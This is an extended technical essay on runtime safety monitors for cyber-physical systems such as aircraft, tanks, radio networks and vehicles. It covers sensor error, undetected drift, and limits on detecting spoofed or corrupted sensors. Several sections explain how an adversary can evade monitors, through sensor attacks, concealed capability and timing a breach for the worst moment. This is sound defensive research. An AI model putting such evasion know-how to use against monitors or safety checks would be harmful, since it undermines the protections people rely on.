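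For example, suppose the ownship flies at speed 1 (the model has no units) and the intruder crosses its path at a right angle, 3 units ahead and 0.1 to the side. If the intruder's speed is v, then M = 3v + 0.1, and the rule requires 3v + 0.1 > 1 + v. At v = 0.5 this gives 1.6 > 1.5, so an ownship with a perfect sensor may fly straight on. With Δ = 0.1, an intruder measured at 0.5 may be flying at 0.4, where the rule fails because 1.3 < 1.4. The ownship then has to circle, which the other rule permits here at any intruder speed.

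Circular flight also makes the monitor harder to derive, since its equations have solutions with sines and cosines, which real arithmetic cannot express. The only fact the safety proof needs about the straight path is that M does not change while both aircraft fly straight. So Mitsch and Platzer replace the differential equation with "the aircraft may move anywhere, as long as M stays the same", with a similar quantity for the circle, and derive the monitor from that. Their Theorem 6 shows that passing this looser check still preserves J. An intruder that moves along the expected relative path at the wrong pace causes no alarm, because the proof does not depend on its pace.

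### The pairwise check and slow drift

The monitor described so far compares two consecutive readings, which Mitsch and Platzer call pairwise consistency. In their example, the intruder flies at a speed of 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, so the speed readings can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The monitor has to accept a reading of 0.4 followed by 0.6, so it checks that consecutive speed readings differ by at most 2Δ = 0.2.

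The monitor checks each step afresh from the latest reading, so the speed can creep up without raising an alarm. In the run that Mitsch and Platzer plot, the readings scatter around the true speed for the first few steps, then drift away from it at steps 6 and 7. The monitor passes both of these steps and raises an alarm at step 8, when the speed reading changes by more than 0.2 at once.

Their Corollary 1 shows that, over n steps, the true value can drift from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without being noticed, because the readings can move by 2Δ in each step and the sensor can be wrong by Δ at the start and at the end. For n = 10 and Δ = 0.1 the bound is 2.2, so an intruder predicted to be flying at 0.5 may be flying at 2.7.

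Proposition 2 of the paper gives a smaller bound of 2Δ for a single step, which seems to be a slip. An intruder that speeds up from 0.3 to 0.7 can produce readings of 0.4 and 0.6. The step passes, although the true speed has changed by 4Δ, as the corollary allows for n = 1.

Theorem 4 remains true during the drift, and J is true at every reading that passes. But the alarm gives little warning. Avoiding another aircraft takes many cycles, and a manoeuvre that was safe against an intruder at 0.5 may leave no safe choice against one at 1.5. Mitsch and Platzer conclude that a controller that relies on the pairwise check must allow for the entire possible drift, which severely restricts its motion.

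### The rolling estimate

The remedy is to remember which true values are still possible. A rolling state estimator stores two numbers, l and u, so that the true value should lie between ŷ + l and ŷ + u. With each new reading, it moves this interval by the change that the model predicts and then cuts off whatever lies more than Δ from the reading. For a constant speed the predicted change is zero, and the update is

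`l = max(−Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + l₀)` and `u = min(Δ, ŷ₀ − ŷ + u₀)`

where ŷ₀, l₀ and u₀ are the values from the previous step. The interval never gets wider, and with ordinary sensor noise it usually gets narrower. If no value in it can explain the next reading, the monitor raises an alarm.

Here is an illustrative run with Δ = 0.1, in which the intruder starts to accelerate after step 3.

| Step | True speed | Reading | Change in reading | Constant speeds that fit all readings |
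|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.10 | none, rolling alarm |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.15 | |
| 6 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.25, pairwise alarm | |

The rolling monitor reports the acceleration two steps earlier and also limits the total drift. As long as it raises no alarm, all readings lie within Δ of one common speed, and each true speed lies within Δ of its reading. Any two true speeds can therefore differ by at most 4Δ = 0.4, no matter how many steps separate them.

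According to Theorem 5, the controller can also use the narrower interval. After step 3, it would only have to be safe for speeds between 0.50 and 0.54, whereas the latest reading alone would require it to allow for anything from 0.50 to 0.70. I would be careful with this, because the last step of the proof assumes that the true value lies inside the narrowed interval, while a working sensor guarantees only that it lies within Δ of the reading. The true value can fall outside the narrowed interval when the intruder breaks the model's assumption of constant speed, which is the case the monitor exists for. Suppose the intruder accelerates to 0.62 right after step 2, and the sensor reads 0.55. The reading is within tolerance and fits every speed from 0.46 to 0.54, so the monitor passes the step, and the controller plans for at most 0.54 while the intruder moves at 0.62.

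Using the rolling interval only for alarms avoids this, provided the controller keeps planning for the full ±Δ around the latest reading. Every step that passes the rolling check also passes the pairwise check, so Theorem 4 applies.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, also start from a dL proof and aim for a controller that becomes less cautious as it learns more. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θ times the commanded acceleration, plus φ, where θ and φ are known only within bounds. The controller assumes the weakest braking the current bounds allow, so the train can brake later as measurements tighten them. The proof rules require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

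Another example is a train on a track of unknown slope. The slope's effect can change by at most k per metre, so an existing bound on that effect loosens at the rate k·v while the train moves at speed v. An estimator for an intruder that may change speed would need a similar rule, with a limit on the intruder's acceleration in place of k.

Mitsch and Platzer assume a hard limit Δ on every sensor error and prove a theorem that involves no probabilities. Feng and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which has no hard limit, so their bounds can be wrong with some small probability and their safety guarantee is probabilistic.

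### Recovery after an alarm

The 2018 paper also states precisely what a fallback controller can achieve. It defines a fallback as any program that issues only commands the verified controller could have issued, so its commands satisfy the controller monitor.

Theorem 1 is about bad commands. Suppose J is true and the control software chooses a command that fails the controller monitor. The command has not reached the actuators yet, so the machine can discard it and use the fallback's command instead. If the plant then behaves as modelled, J stays true.

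Theorem 2, on physical deviations, is weaker than it may look, because it does not cover a fallback that starts after the monitor detects the deviation. Consider three consecutive states, at steps 2, 3 and 4, where the change from step 2 to step 3 passes the model monitor and the change from step 3 to step 4 fails. The theorem states that if the fallback takes over at step 3 and the plant follows the model from there, J is true in the resulting state. But the monitor cannot raise its alarm until step 4, after the deviation has happened.

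In the run above, the intruder had already sped up by step 4, and the ownship had spent a full cycle on a course chosen for a slower intruder. For the tank, suppose again that an unmodelled inflow of 0.1 lifts the level from 0.4 to 1.1. Theorem 2 correctly implies that a fallback acting at 0.4, in a tank without the extra inflow, would have prevented the overflow, but the real tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer accordingly say only that a physical violation would be recoverable "in the model" if the fallback stepped in at its start.

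The prediction monitor closes this gap, but only for deviations within its bound δ.

### Working sensors as a premise

Theorems 4 and 5 assume non-faulty sensors, meaning every reading is within Δ of the true value. This excludes sensors that freeze, occasionally return a wild value, or have slipped out of calibration by more than Δ, as well as false readings fed in by an attacker. Mitsch and Platzer leave such cases to sensor fusion, software that compares several sensors and corrects outliers before the readings reach the monitor.

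The monitors react to some of these faults. If the intruder's speed reading suddenly falls to zero, the jump exceeds 2Δ and raises an alarm, although the alarm does not show whether the sensor or the intruder is at fault. If the sensor instead freezes at 0.5 while the intruder accelerates, every reading fits a constant speed, so neither the pairwise nor the rolling check raises an alarm.

Deliberate interference is even harder to handle. In a simulation in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026), false sensor readings steered a system into an unsafe state, although its controller was safe under ordinary disturbances. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) relies on a weaker premise, that only a limited number of sensors give false readings.

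### Monitors for streams of noisy readings

A single tolerance Δ treats all errors alike, but real sensor errors have at least two parts, a constant offset from poor calibration and a random error that differs with each reading. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, build this distinction, taken from the measurement standard ISO 5725, into the monitoring language RLola. RLola monitors compute new quantities from a stream of readings, such as a position from a series of movements, and raise an alarm when a stated condition is met.

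Separating constant error from random error gives a tighter limit on undetected drift. Suppose that 0.08 of the 0.1 tolerance in the flight example is a constant calibration error and only 0.02 is random. The constant error cancels when the monitor compares two readings, so readings of a constant speed can differ by at most 0.04, instead of the 0.2 that the single tolerance allowed. Even the pairwise check would then limit the undetected change over ten steps to 0.44 instead of 2.2.

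Online and offline monitors differ in a similar way to pairwise and rolling checks. At every moment, the online monitor tests whether some true history fits the readings and avoids the alarm condition *at that moment*. The offline monitor tests a complete recording for one true history that avoids the condition at *all* moments. In an example from Finkbeiner and colleagues, a warehouse robot adds up its movements to track its position. At two points of its path the readings put it near the edge of its permitted area, but the online monitor accepts both because less than 65 per cent of the possible range lies outside. The offline check finds a contradiction, because the robot can have been inside at the first point only if the calibration error was positive, which doesn't fit the reading at the second. The online monitor misses this because it discards old equations to keep its memory use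 constant, and the offline check comes too late to stop the robot. The rolling estimator of Mitsch and Platzer gets some of the benefit of a history while storing only two numbers, but it works only for a quantity whose change the model predicts, such as a constant speed.

Memory is the main difficulty for monitors that do longer calculations. If a monitor represents uncertain values as intervals, errors that should cancel do not. For example, [2, 6] minus [2, 6] gives [−4, 4], even if both intervals stand for the same reading and the answer must be zero. RLola avoids this by giving each error a symbol ε that can be anything from −1 to 1. The reading becomes 4 + 2ε, and subtracting it from itself gives zero. But every new reading adds a new symbol, and after a day's operation there are far too many to store.

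Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, solve this with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

`c + d₁g₁ + … + dₖgₖ`, with every dᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₖ are the generators, one for each error symbol. In two dimensions it is a polygon that is symmetric about its centre. When the number of generators exceeds a limit, the monitor replaces the zonotope with a larger one that contains it, has the same centre, and needs fewer generators.

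Their Theorem 1 shows how the uncertainty added by the larger zonotope affects alarms. A condition such as "the position is beyond 4" counts as met if more than a fraction p of the possible range lies beyond 4. The larger zonotope widens the range equally on both sides, which moves the fraction beyond the limit towards one half. The monitor therefore raises every alarm that an exact calculation would raise if p is at most 0.5, and raises no extra alarms if p is at least 0.5.

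A monitor with p = 0.5 can still miss violations. If 40 per cent of the range lies beyond the limit, the robot may be outside it, but neither the exact calculation nor the monitor raises an alarm. To catch every violation that the error bounds allow, p has to be zero. Finkbeiner and colleagues use 0.01 in their robot example, which comes close.

Low thresholds cause false alarms, and their number depends on the method used to enlarge the zonotope. In that robot example, with simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the false-positive rate was between 2.5 and 6.6 per cent, and replacing the zonotope with a plain box was the worst method. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, tested a harder case, a simulated robot arm with five joints that must keep out of a forbidden region. With a medium memory limit, the best single method had a false-positive rate of 29.7 per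 cent. Monitors that chose among four methods at each step reduced this to between 1.8 and 5.1 per cent, depending on how they chose. These monitors used one method in more than 84 per cent of cases, although it had done badly alone, apparently because an occasional step with another method keeps the zonotope in a shape that the main method handles well.

Krsmanović and colleagues found no missed violation in about 700,000 monitored events. Since their theory rules out misses, this mostly confirms that the software is correct. They counted misses and false alarms by comparison with a monitor that never reduces its zonotope. They also tested on a simulated arm whose errors stay within the modelled bounds, which cannot show what happens when real errors exceed them.

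A passed check means less in RLola than in ModelPlex. If the robot passes the RLola check, it is inside the fence, up to the threshold p and the assumed errors. It may still be moving towards the fence too fast to stop, which the invariant J would rule out. An engineer could write such an invariant as an RLola condition, but would need a separate proof that the controller preserves it. But RLola can track quantities that build up over thousands of noisy readings, while the 2018 method has only the interval [l, u] for them.

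## Theorems: when no monitor can tell safe from unsafe

In the flight example, a speed sensor that freezes at 0.5 while the intruder accelerates passes both the pairwise and the rolling check. No check on that sensor alone can distinguish this case from a working sensor tracking an intruder that really flies at 0.5, because the readings are the same.

Let obs(w) be the sequence of readings that a run w produces. A monitor is a function from such sequences to a verdict, alarm or no alarm. If w is unsafe, w′ is safe and obs(w) = obs(w′), the monitor gives both runs the same verdict, so it either raises a false alarm on w′ or misses w. This holds however the monitor computes its verdict, so unlimited computing power and a perfect model of the machine don't help. A monitor that decides partly by chance raises its alarm with the same probability in both runs.

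The converse is also true, at least for models with finitely many states. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that a monitor can report every fault within D steps and never raise a false alarm, unless the model contains two runs, one with a fault and one without, whose observations are the same until D steps after the fault.

Which pairs exist depends on the model as well as the sensors. The theorems on bounded sensor error assume that every reading is close to the true value, which excludes the run with the frozen sensor. Only the harmless run then fits the readings, and the monitor correctly passes it. If the assumption is false, the excluded run can happen, and the monitor will pass that too.

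### Monitorability, diagnosability and opacity

Researchers in runtime verification, the study of checking systems by observing them as they run, have named several ways observation can fall short. Bollig illustrates them with sequences of letters. In the versions below, the letters are the colours of a lamp on a pump whose seal may crack. An observer sees only the lamp.

A system is **diagnosable** if there is a fixed delay D such that, D steps after any hidden fault, every run that fits the observations contains a fault. If the lamp turns red two steps after a crack and never otherwise, the crack is diagnosable with D = 2. If the lamp stays green whether or not there is a crack, the crack is not diagnosable. It is also not diagnosable if the lamp always turns red after a crack but there is no limit on how long this takes, because no D is large enough. Detection without a time limit is little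 use for safety, since the fallback controller has to take over before the damage is done.

A system is **opaque** if an observer can never be certain, at any point in any run, that a secret event has happened. The pump whose lamp is always green is opaque with respect to cracks. The notion comes from work on confidentiality, where the goal is to hide the event. An observer of an opaque system may still be able to rule the event out, for example if the lamp sometimes turns blue, but only on pumps with a sound seal.

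Opacity is a stronger condition than non-diagnosability. If some cracks turn the lamp red and others leave it green forever, the pump is neither diagnosable nor opaque. Watching the lamp is still worthwhile if cracks are accidents, because it reveals some of them. But an opponent who can choose how to damage the seal may choose only cracks that never turn the lamp red.

A claim about a whole run is **monitorable** if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some finite continuation would settle it. "The lamp never turns red" is monitorable because a red lamp refutes it, although no finite observation can confirm it. "The lamp turns green again and again forever" is not monitorable, since any finite sequence of green and red steps leaves both outcomes possible. Other claims can become impossible to settle partway through a run. "The lamp is green at the second step, or it turns green again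 and again forever" is settled if the lamp is green at the second step, but if the lamp is red then, no later observation can settle it.

The tank's safety condition is also monitorable, because an overflow shows that it has been violated. The definition does not require the verdict to come early enough to prevent the violation.

For finite models, an algorithm can check diagnosability with a given delay in polynomial time, before the machine runs. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time. Bollig notes that once events carry real-valued times, questions about what an observer knows quickly become undecidable. Hybrid programs can express such timed models, so no general algorithm can answer these questions for them.

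### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

The same limit applies to sensors under an adversary's control. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same output in normal operation. For linear models, it shows that feeding test signals into the machine does not help a monitor detect such an attack. A known signal changes the readings from the attacked and normal runs by the same amount, so the readings remain identical.

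More sensors can help, and Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, determined how many a linear system needs. Their model is

`x(t+1) = A·x(t)` and `y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)`

where x lists the n quantities that make up the state and y lists the readings of p sensors. The matrices A and C are known. The error e is zero for every working sensor and can be any number at all for a corrupted one. The adversary controls at most q sensors, always the same ones, and nobody knows which. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the true state can be recovered from T rounds of readings if and only if, for every z other than zero,

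`|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q`

Here z is the difference between two candidate states, and "supp" is the set of sensors whose readings that difference changes. Any two distinct states must therefore give different readings on more than 2q sensors.

The factor of two comes from having two explanations to compare. Suppose q = 2 and two candidate states differ on only four sensors. If two of the four readings fit one state and the other two fit the other, either pair could be the corrupted one. If a fifth sensor also distinguishes the states, one explanation requires at least three corrupted sensors and can be ruled out.

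For the tank, three level sensors tolerate one corrupted sensor, and two tolerate none. The state of a car approaching a wall at constant speed has two parts, distance and speed. Distance sensors reveal a difference in speed between two candidate states by the next reading, but a speed sensor can never distinguish states that differ only in distance.

| Sensors on the car | Sensors that show a difference in distance alone | Sensors that show a difference in speed | Corrupted sensors tolerated |
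|---|---|---|---|
| 2 distance, 2 speed | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 distance, 1 speed | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 distance, 3 speed | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Fawzi and colleagues also show that the tolerable number is always less than half the sensors, and that for almost all matrices A and C it is the largest whole number below half, which is one for four sensors. The car with two sensors of each kind is an exception because its speed sensors do not respond to distance. Exact zeros like this are common in the matrices of real machines, so the result for almost all matrices may not apply to those machines.

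After n rounds of readings, watching for longer does not increase the number of tolerable corruptions, so two rounds are enough for the car.

*Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives the condition in the form that later work uses. A system is s-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed. The state can be recovered despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. This is equivalent to the earlier condition because removing sensors makes two states indistinguishable exactly when the remaining sensors give the same readings for both.

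Both works assume that the set of corrupted sensors does not change. They argue that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. If the adversary can switch between sensors quickly, the theorem does not apply.

### Control when several states remain plausible

A car with two distance sensors and two speed sensors cannot always determine its distance from the wall if one sensor gives false readings, but it can narrow the distance down. If one distance sensor reads 40 metres and the other 60, and the readings are otherwise consistent, a driver would brake as if the wall were 40 metres away.

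Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, turn this into a method. If the system is s-sparse observable, the readings leave only finitely many plausible states, even when 2s-sparse observability fails. The controller then searches for a command that is safe in all of these states. If the system is not even s-sparse observable, some false readings leave infinitely many plausible states.

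Sometimes no command is safe for every plausible state. For example, when a car is between two lorries, one set of readings may put it five metres behind the front lorry and another may put it five metres ahead of the rear one. Accelerating is dangerous if the first set is right, and braking is dangerous if the second is.

Tan and colleagues also give a condition that engineers can check in advance. Any difference between states that 2s corrupted sensors could hide must not affect the safety condition, now or later. For example, suppose the safety condition for the car with two sensors of each kind is a speed limit. One false sensor may leave the distance in doubt but never the speed, so the car can keep to the limit. Whether the car tolerates a false sensor therefore depends on the safety condition.

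*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's results to nonlinear motion. It proves that a nonlinear version of 2s-sparse observability is enough to recover the state, and tests the filter in a simulation of a vehicle that drives and turns. The group had earlier tried the linear version on a quadrotor. The adversary is assumed to know everything about the system and the defence, but the controller must also know exactly how the vehicle moves.

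### A condition for monitors that switch controllers

The results so far concern estimating a state or choosing a safe command. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, instead asks what a Simplex-style monitor needs in order to switch controllers at the right time. This single-author preprint is about mobile radio networks, where a learned controller shifts traffic between neighbouring cells and a verified fallback must prevent overload.

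Al-Eryani uses three nested sets of states. The safe set contains every state without overload. The recoverable region, as in Simplex, lies inside the safe set, and the trigger set lies inside the recoverable region. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge while the state is in the trigger set. His first theorem covers a monitor that switches only after the state has left the trigger set. If measurements are noise-free and switching is instantaneous, this monitor keeps the network safe against q corrupted measurement channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable.

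His second theorem weakens the requirement. The monitor needs only the safety-relevant output, meaning the quantities that appear in the safety condition, so it is enough that 2q corrupted channels can't hide a difference in that output. In a model network of six cells in a ring, the monitor can tolerate one corrupted channel if the safety condition concerns every cell, two if it concerns a single cell, and three if it concerns only total traffic. Tan and colleagues had already used the same condition, in other notation, as sufficient for safe control. Al-Eryani adds that it is necessary for a monitor of this kind.

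The words "only after the state has left the trigger set" are essential because a monitor that always runs the fallback is safe but makes the learned controller useless. Al-Eryani recommends a set-valued monitor, which switches to the fallback as soon as *any* plausible state lies outside the trigger set. It never misses a dangerous state if the true state is among the plausible ones, but an adversary can make it switch unnecessarily. The table gives the results of one simulated attack, in which a cell is overloaded at 1.

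| Monitor | Largest load deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on one plausible state, which the adversary selects | 52.9 | never |
| Fits all readings by least squares, the usual practice | 0.77 | step 14 |
| Switches whenever plausible states disagree | 0.23 | step 5 |
| Set-valued | 0.58 | step 13 |
| Set-valued, without projecting old estimates to the present | 18.5 | step 18, too late |

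The least-squares monitor's good result here is consistent with the theorem. A safe run with identical readings exists, and the monitor would have switched in that run too, which would have been a false alarm. The last row matters for any fast machine because estimating the state takes several rounds of readings. The estimate therefore describes a past state, and the monitor has to project it forward.

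The exact theorem is unusable with noisy readings, because noise hides small differences between states. For noise with a known bound, Al-Eryani compares the noise with a margin that measures how strongly the least visible safety-relevant difference shows up in the readings. If the margin is too small, the set-valued monitor stays safe but takes control away from the learned controller unnecessarily. In his reference network, the noise over one estimation window can be at most about 0.046, where 1 is overload.

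### Three trusted counters

Some measurements in a radio network come from handsets, which an adversary may own, while others come from counters inside the base station, which handsets can't falsify. If the adversary can corrupt only the handset channels, the condition has to cover only those.

With six handset channels and three trusted counters, the network tolerates two corrupted channels if any channel may be corrupt. If only handset channels may be corrupt, it tolerates all six, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the handsets. With two counters in the tested positions, it tolerates one corrupted channel in either case. Two counters in neighbouring cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring.

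I would be cautious about the first theorem's "if" direction. Its proof borrows the state-recovery step from Fawzi and colleagues, whose model has no unknown disturbances. Al-Eryani's network has a bounded disturbance, so the monitor can't determine the state exactly even without measurement noise. The theorem seems to need zero disturbance as well.

According to Al-Eryani, the "only if" direction also requires that the learned controller be able to drive the system into the states that the corrupted channels hide. The controller could not do this on the six-cell ring with only one or two actuators, so that system may be safe even though the observability condition fails.

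The number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate is also easy to overestimate. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data, an error of about 0.14 per cent in the matrix A raised the computed number from one to three. Suppose a fitted model of the car has the speed sensors responding very slightly to distance, by 0.001 metres per second for each metre. All four sensors would then count as showing a difference in distance, and the car would appear to tolerate one corrupted sensor, but no speed sensor is precise enough to detect that difference. The margin hardly changed in Al-Eryani's test, so he recommends counting only differences above a stated minimum.

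### From radio networks to vehicles

The basic limit carries over unchanged because it requires only that two runs have the same readings. The 2q count carries over to vehicles with linear models, and Tan and colleagues extend the recovery half of that result to nonlinear ones. The numbers two and six do not carry over because they are specific to one six-cell ring, and Al-Eryani himself claims only that the mechanisms generalize.

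The trusted counters are the hardest part to transfer. Tan and colleagues cite attacks on a vehicle's speed encoder and, using sound, on a robot's inertial sensors, so a vehicle's wheel and motion sensors may not be trustworthy equivalents. Even if nobody could tamper with them, these sensors would measure only the vehicle itself. To locate other vehicles, a vehicle needs cameras, radar or messages, which all depend on outside signals.

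A monitor is worst off when it can read only the messages of other agents. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor, which compares the messages with models of the agents, tolerates no corrupted channels. He tested one that scores agents by how well their reports agree. It caught an agent that was simply wrong, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the agents drew correct conclusions from corrupted measurements, no score fell below 0.48 while the network went far into overload. A car that knows another car's position only from that car's broadcasts has the same problem.

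### True readings of a condition somebody caused

An adversary can attack without falsifying any data. For example, a handset owner can deliberately create heavy traffic in one cell, which the handset will report accurately. Every integrity check passes, because these checks verify who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not why the traffic is heavy. Similarly, a driver might stop in front of an automated car just to hold it up, and the car's radar would measure the gap correctly.

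None of Al-Eryani's theorems covers this adversary, who changes the state and leaves the measurements intact. The monitor therefore receives the true state and can switch to the fallback in time, so safety depends on how strong the fallback is. In a simulation of the network, the fallback handled two extra sessions per period but not five, although the monitor switched correctly in both cases.

The base station can compute a reading correctly from inputs the adversary selected, so that the reading is neither forged nor true. To cover this case, Al-Eryani sets a limit on how far the adversary can shift each channel, instead of classifying channels as trusted or untrusted. The reference network tolerates a shift of up to about 0.13 on every handset channel at once.

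Correct sensor readings can also leave out the fact that determines whether the situation is safe, such as a hostile drone's unused engine power. Stronger authentication and additional speed sensors would not reveal it, since every reading is already correct.

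## Worked analysis: assumptions about an opponent

The safety proof for a machine operating near an opponent relies on adversary assumptions, which are statements about the opponent, such as its maximum speed. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes assumptions as the bridge between a theorem about a model and a fact about a real machine. It also requires an assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that it would be false in some possible situation. "Hostile drones fly at most 30 metres per second" is falsifiable because a drone could fly faster.

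Whether a monitor would notice the faster drone is a separate question. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers and sorted them by subject, including other agents, human behaviour, and faults and tampering. They left out research on the security of these systems for practical reasons. For analysing an opponent, it is more useful to sort assumptions by what appears in the monitor's readings when each assumption is false.

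### Six ways to be wrong about a drone

A fictional supply vehicle needs 8 seconds to reach cover. Its safety proof assumes that hostile drones fly at most 30 metres per second, so the vehicle must set off while a drone is at least 240 metres away.

| What is false | What the readings show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A measured bound, with time left to recover | A breach, early enough | The radar clocks a drone at 50 m/s from 2 km away, which leaves the vehicle 40 seconds. |
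| A measured bound, by a small margin | No breach between two readings, but one over a longer history | A drone approaches at 32 m/s, and the radar measures distance only to within 10 metres. |
| A measured bound, with no time left | A breach, too late | A drone circles 300 metres away at 30 m/s, then dives at 60 m/s and arrives in 5 seconds. |
| A bound that the opponent could break but has not broken (concealed capability) | Nothing yet | The same drone is still circling. |
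| The belief that the model contains everything relevant | Nothing, unless the missing fact disturbs a variable of the model | A second drone approaches, and the model has variables only for the first. |
| A belief about the opponent's purpose (hidden intent) | The same readings for either purpose | A drone that takes photographs and a drone that is about to attack fly the same approach. |

The drone at 32 metres per second gets past a pairwise check in the same way as the slowly drifting intruder in the flight example. With one reading per second, neighbouring readings from an obedient drone can differ by up to 50 metres, 30 from motion and 20 from error. Readings eleven seconds apart can differ by at most 350 metres. This drone has covered 352 in that time, so comparing them reveals the breach if the readings happen to be exact.

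The same false assumption can lead to outcomes in different rows of the table at different times. The diving drone hid its top speed while it circled, and the alarm came too late only because the dive began 300 metres away. The same dive from 2 kilometres would have left the vehicle 33 seconds to respond.

### A pursuer that is faster than assumed

The following example works this out for a simpler machine, with made-up numbers. A ground vehicle drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its controller and monitors run every 0.1 seconds. An opponent approaches it, and the proof assumes that the opponent's speed is at most 1 metre per second.

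The safety condition is passive safety, which in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) means keeping a positive distance to all obstacles while the robot is driving. An obstacle running into the stopped robot does not count as a violation. The proof of passive safety assumes a known maximum speed for the obstacles.

The vehicle may keep driving at full speed for another cycle only if the gap covers three distances:

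- Braking from 2 m/s takes 2 seconds and 2²/(2·1) = 2 metres.
- In those 2 seconds the opponent comes up to 2 metres closer.
- Before the brakes come on, a whole cycle may pass in which the two approach each other at 3 m/s, which uses up 0.3 metres.

The required gap is therefore 2 + 2 + 0.3 = 4.3 metres. With own speed v, braking b, cycle ε and assumed opponent speed V, the general formula is

`v²/(2b) + V·v/b + ε·(v + V)`

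The first two terms form the invariant J, which requires a gap of at least 4 metres at 2 m/s. J stays true during braking because the required gap shrinks at the rate v + V and the real gap shrinks no faster. It also stays true through one more cycle of driving if the gap was at least 4.3 metres beforehand.

Suppose the opponent can move at 2 m/s. The correct gap would be 2 + 4 + 0.4 = 6.4 metres. The opponent approaches at 1 m/s, as the proof assumes, until the gap is 4.31 metres. The gap passes the controller's check and the controller drives on, but at that moment the opponent speeds up to 2 m/s.

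After 0.1 seconds the gap is 3.91 metres. According to the model it should be at least 4.01, so the model monitor raises its alarm at the first reading that could have shown the breach. The fallback brakes immediately. After t seconds of braking, the gap is

`3.91 − 4t + t²/2`

which reaches zero at t ≈ 1.14. The vehicle is then still moving at about 0.86 metres per second. Every formula worked as the theorems promise, and the two collide anyway.

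Even if the opponent slows back to 1 m/s as soon as the alarm sounds, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop and has only 3.91, so they collide while the vehicle is still moving at about 0.09 m/s.

A prediction monitor, which leaves room for a bounded deviation during the next cycle, handles that short burst. If the engineer sets the deviation at 1 m/s, the vehicle has to start braking at a gap of 4.4 metres instead of 4.3, and J is still true when the alarm comes. But an opponent that stays at 2 m/s defeats this monitor too. If it speeds up at a gap of 4.41 metres, the alarm comes at 4.01 metres, and the vehicle is still moving at about 0.82 m/s on contact. J was true when the fallback took over, but J itself contains the false speed V. The fallback's proof assumes the same slow opponent as the main controller's proof, so switching to the fallback does not prevent the collision.

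Faster sampling does not help much either. With a cycle of 0.01 seconds, the rule lets the vehicle come as close as 4.03 metres. An opponent that speeds up when it is 4.04 metres away is reported at 4.00 metres, and the vehicle is still doing 0.83 metres per second on contact. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the two seconds of braking, when the opponent covers 4 metres instead of 2. The cycle matters more when it is long compared with the obstacles' speed. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* gives the example of RoboCup, the robot football competition, where obstacles are fast and sensor data arrive over a communication link. If the vehicle here got a reading only every half second, the cycle term would grow from 0.3 to 1.5 metres.

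Mitsch and Platzer contrast this with ordinary software, where it may be enough to check the critical property itself and suspend the program when it fails. A physical system has "no way of reverting time and trying something else", so the vehicle cannot get back the 0.4 metres of gap it lost during the breach.

If the opponent had sped up at 6.4 metres or more, the vehicle would have stopped in time. If the opponent speeds up between 4.3 and 6.4 metres, the vehicle can't stop in time, even though the monitor reports the breach just as promptly. A runaway trolley would speed up at an arbitrary distance, so the vehicle might still stop in time. But an opponent who knows the vehicle's rule can wait for the worst distance, so an engineer should expect the breach at 4.31 metres.

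Assuming 2 m/s from the start closes this window and costs 2.1 metres of gap.

### Concealed capability and wartime reserve modes

Until the gap is 4.31 metres, the readings are the same whether the opponent's top speed is 1 or 2 metres per second. The proof assumes that the opponent cannot move faster than V, but the readings are evidence only of how fast it has moved so far. The highest observed speed is a lower limit on the opponent's top speed, so it refutes the assumption if it exceeds V and otherwise leaves it open.

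Learning an opponent's limits is different from learning those of one's own machine. Feng and colleagues let a train brake later as measurements tighten the bounds on its acceleration and braking. That works because each use of the brakes gives evidence of their strength, and there is no reason for the train to brake weakly. An opponent that never exceeds 1 m/s in a hundred encounters may have a weak motor, or it may be holding back speed for an encounter that matters. Lowering V after each quiet encounter would give the second kind of opponent an advantage.

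Armed forces plan for this. *JP 3-85* (2020), the US military's joint doctrine for operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, weapons, countermeasures and similar systems. These modes contribute to military effectiveness if opposing commanders are unaware of them or misunderstand them beforehand, but the other side could exploit or neutralise them "if known in advance".

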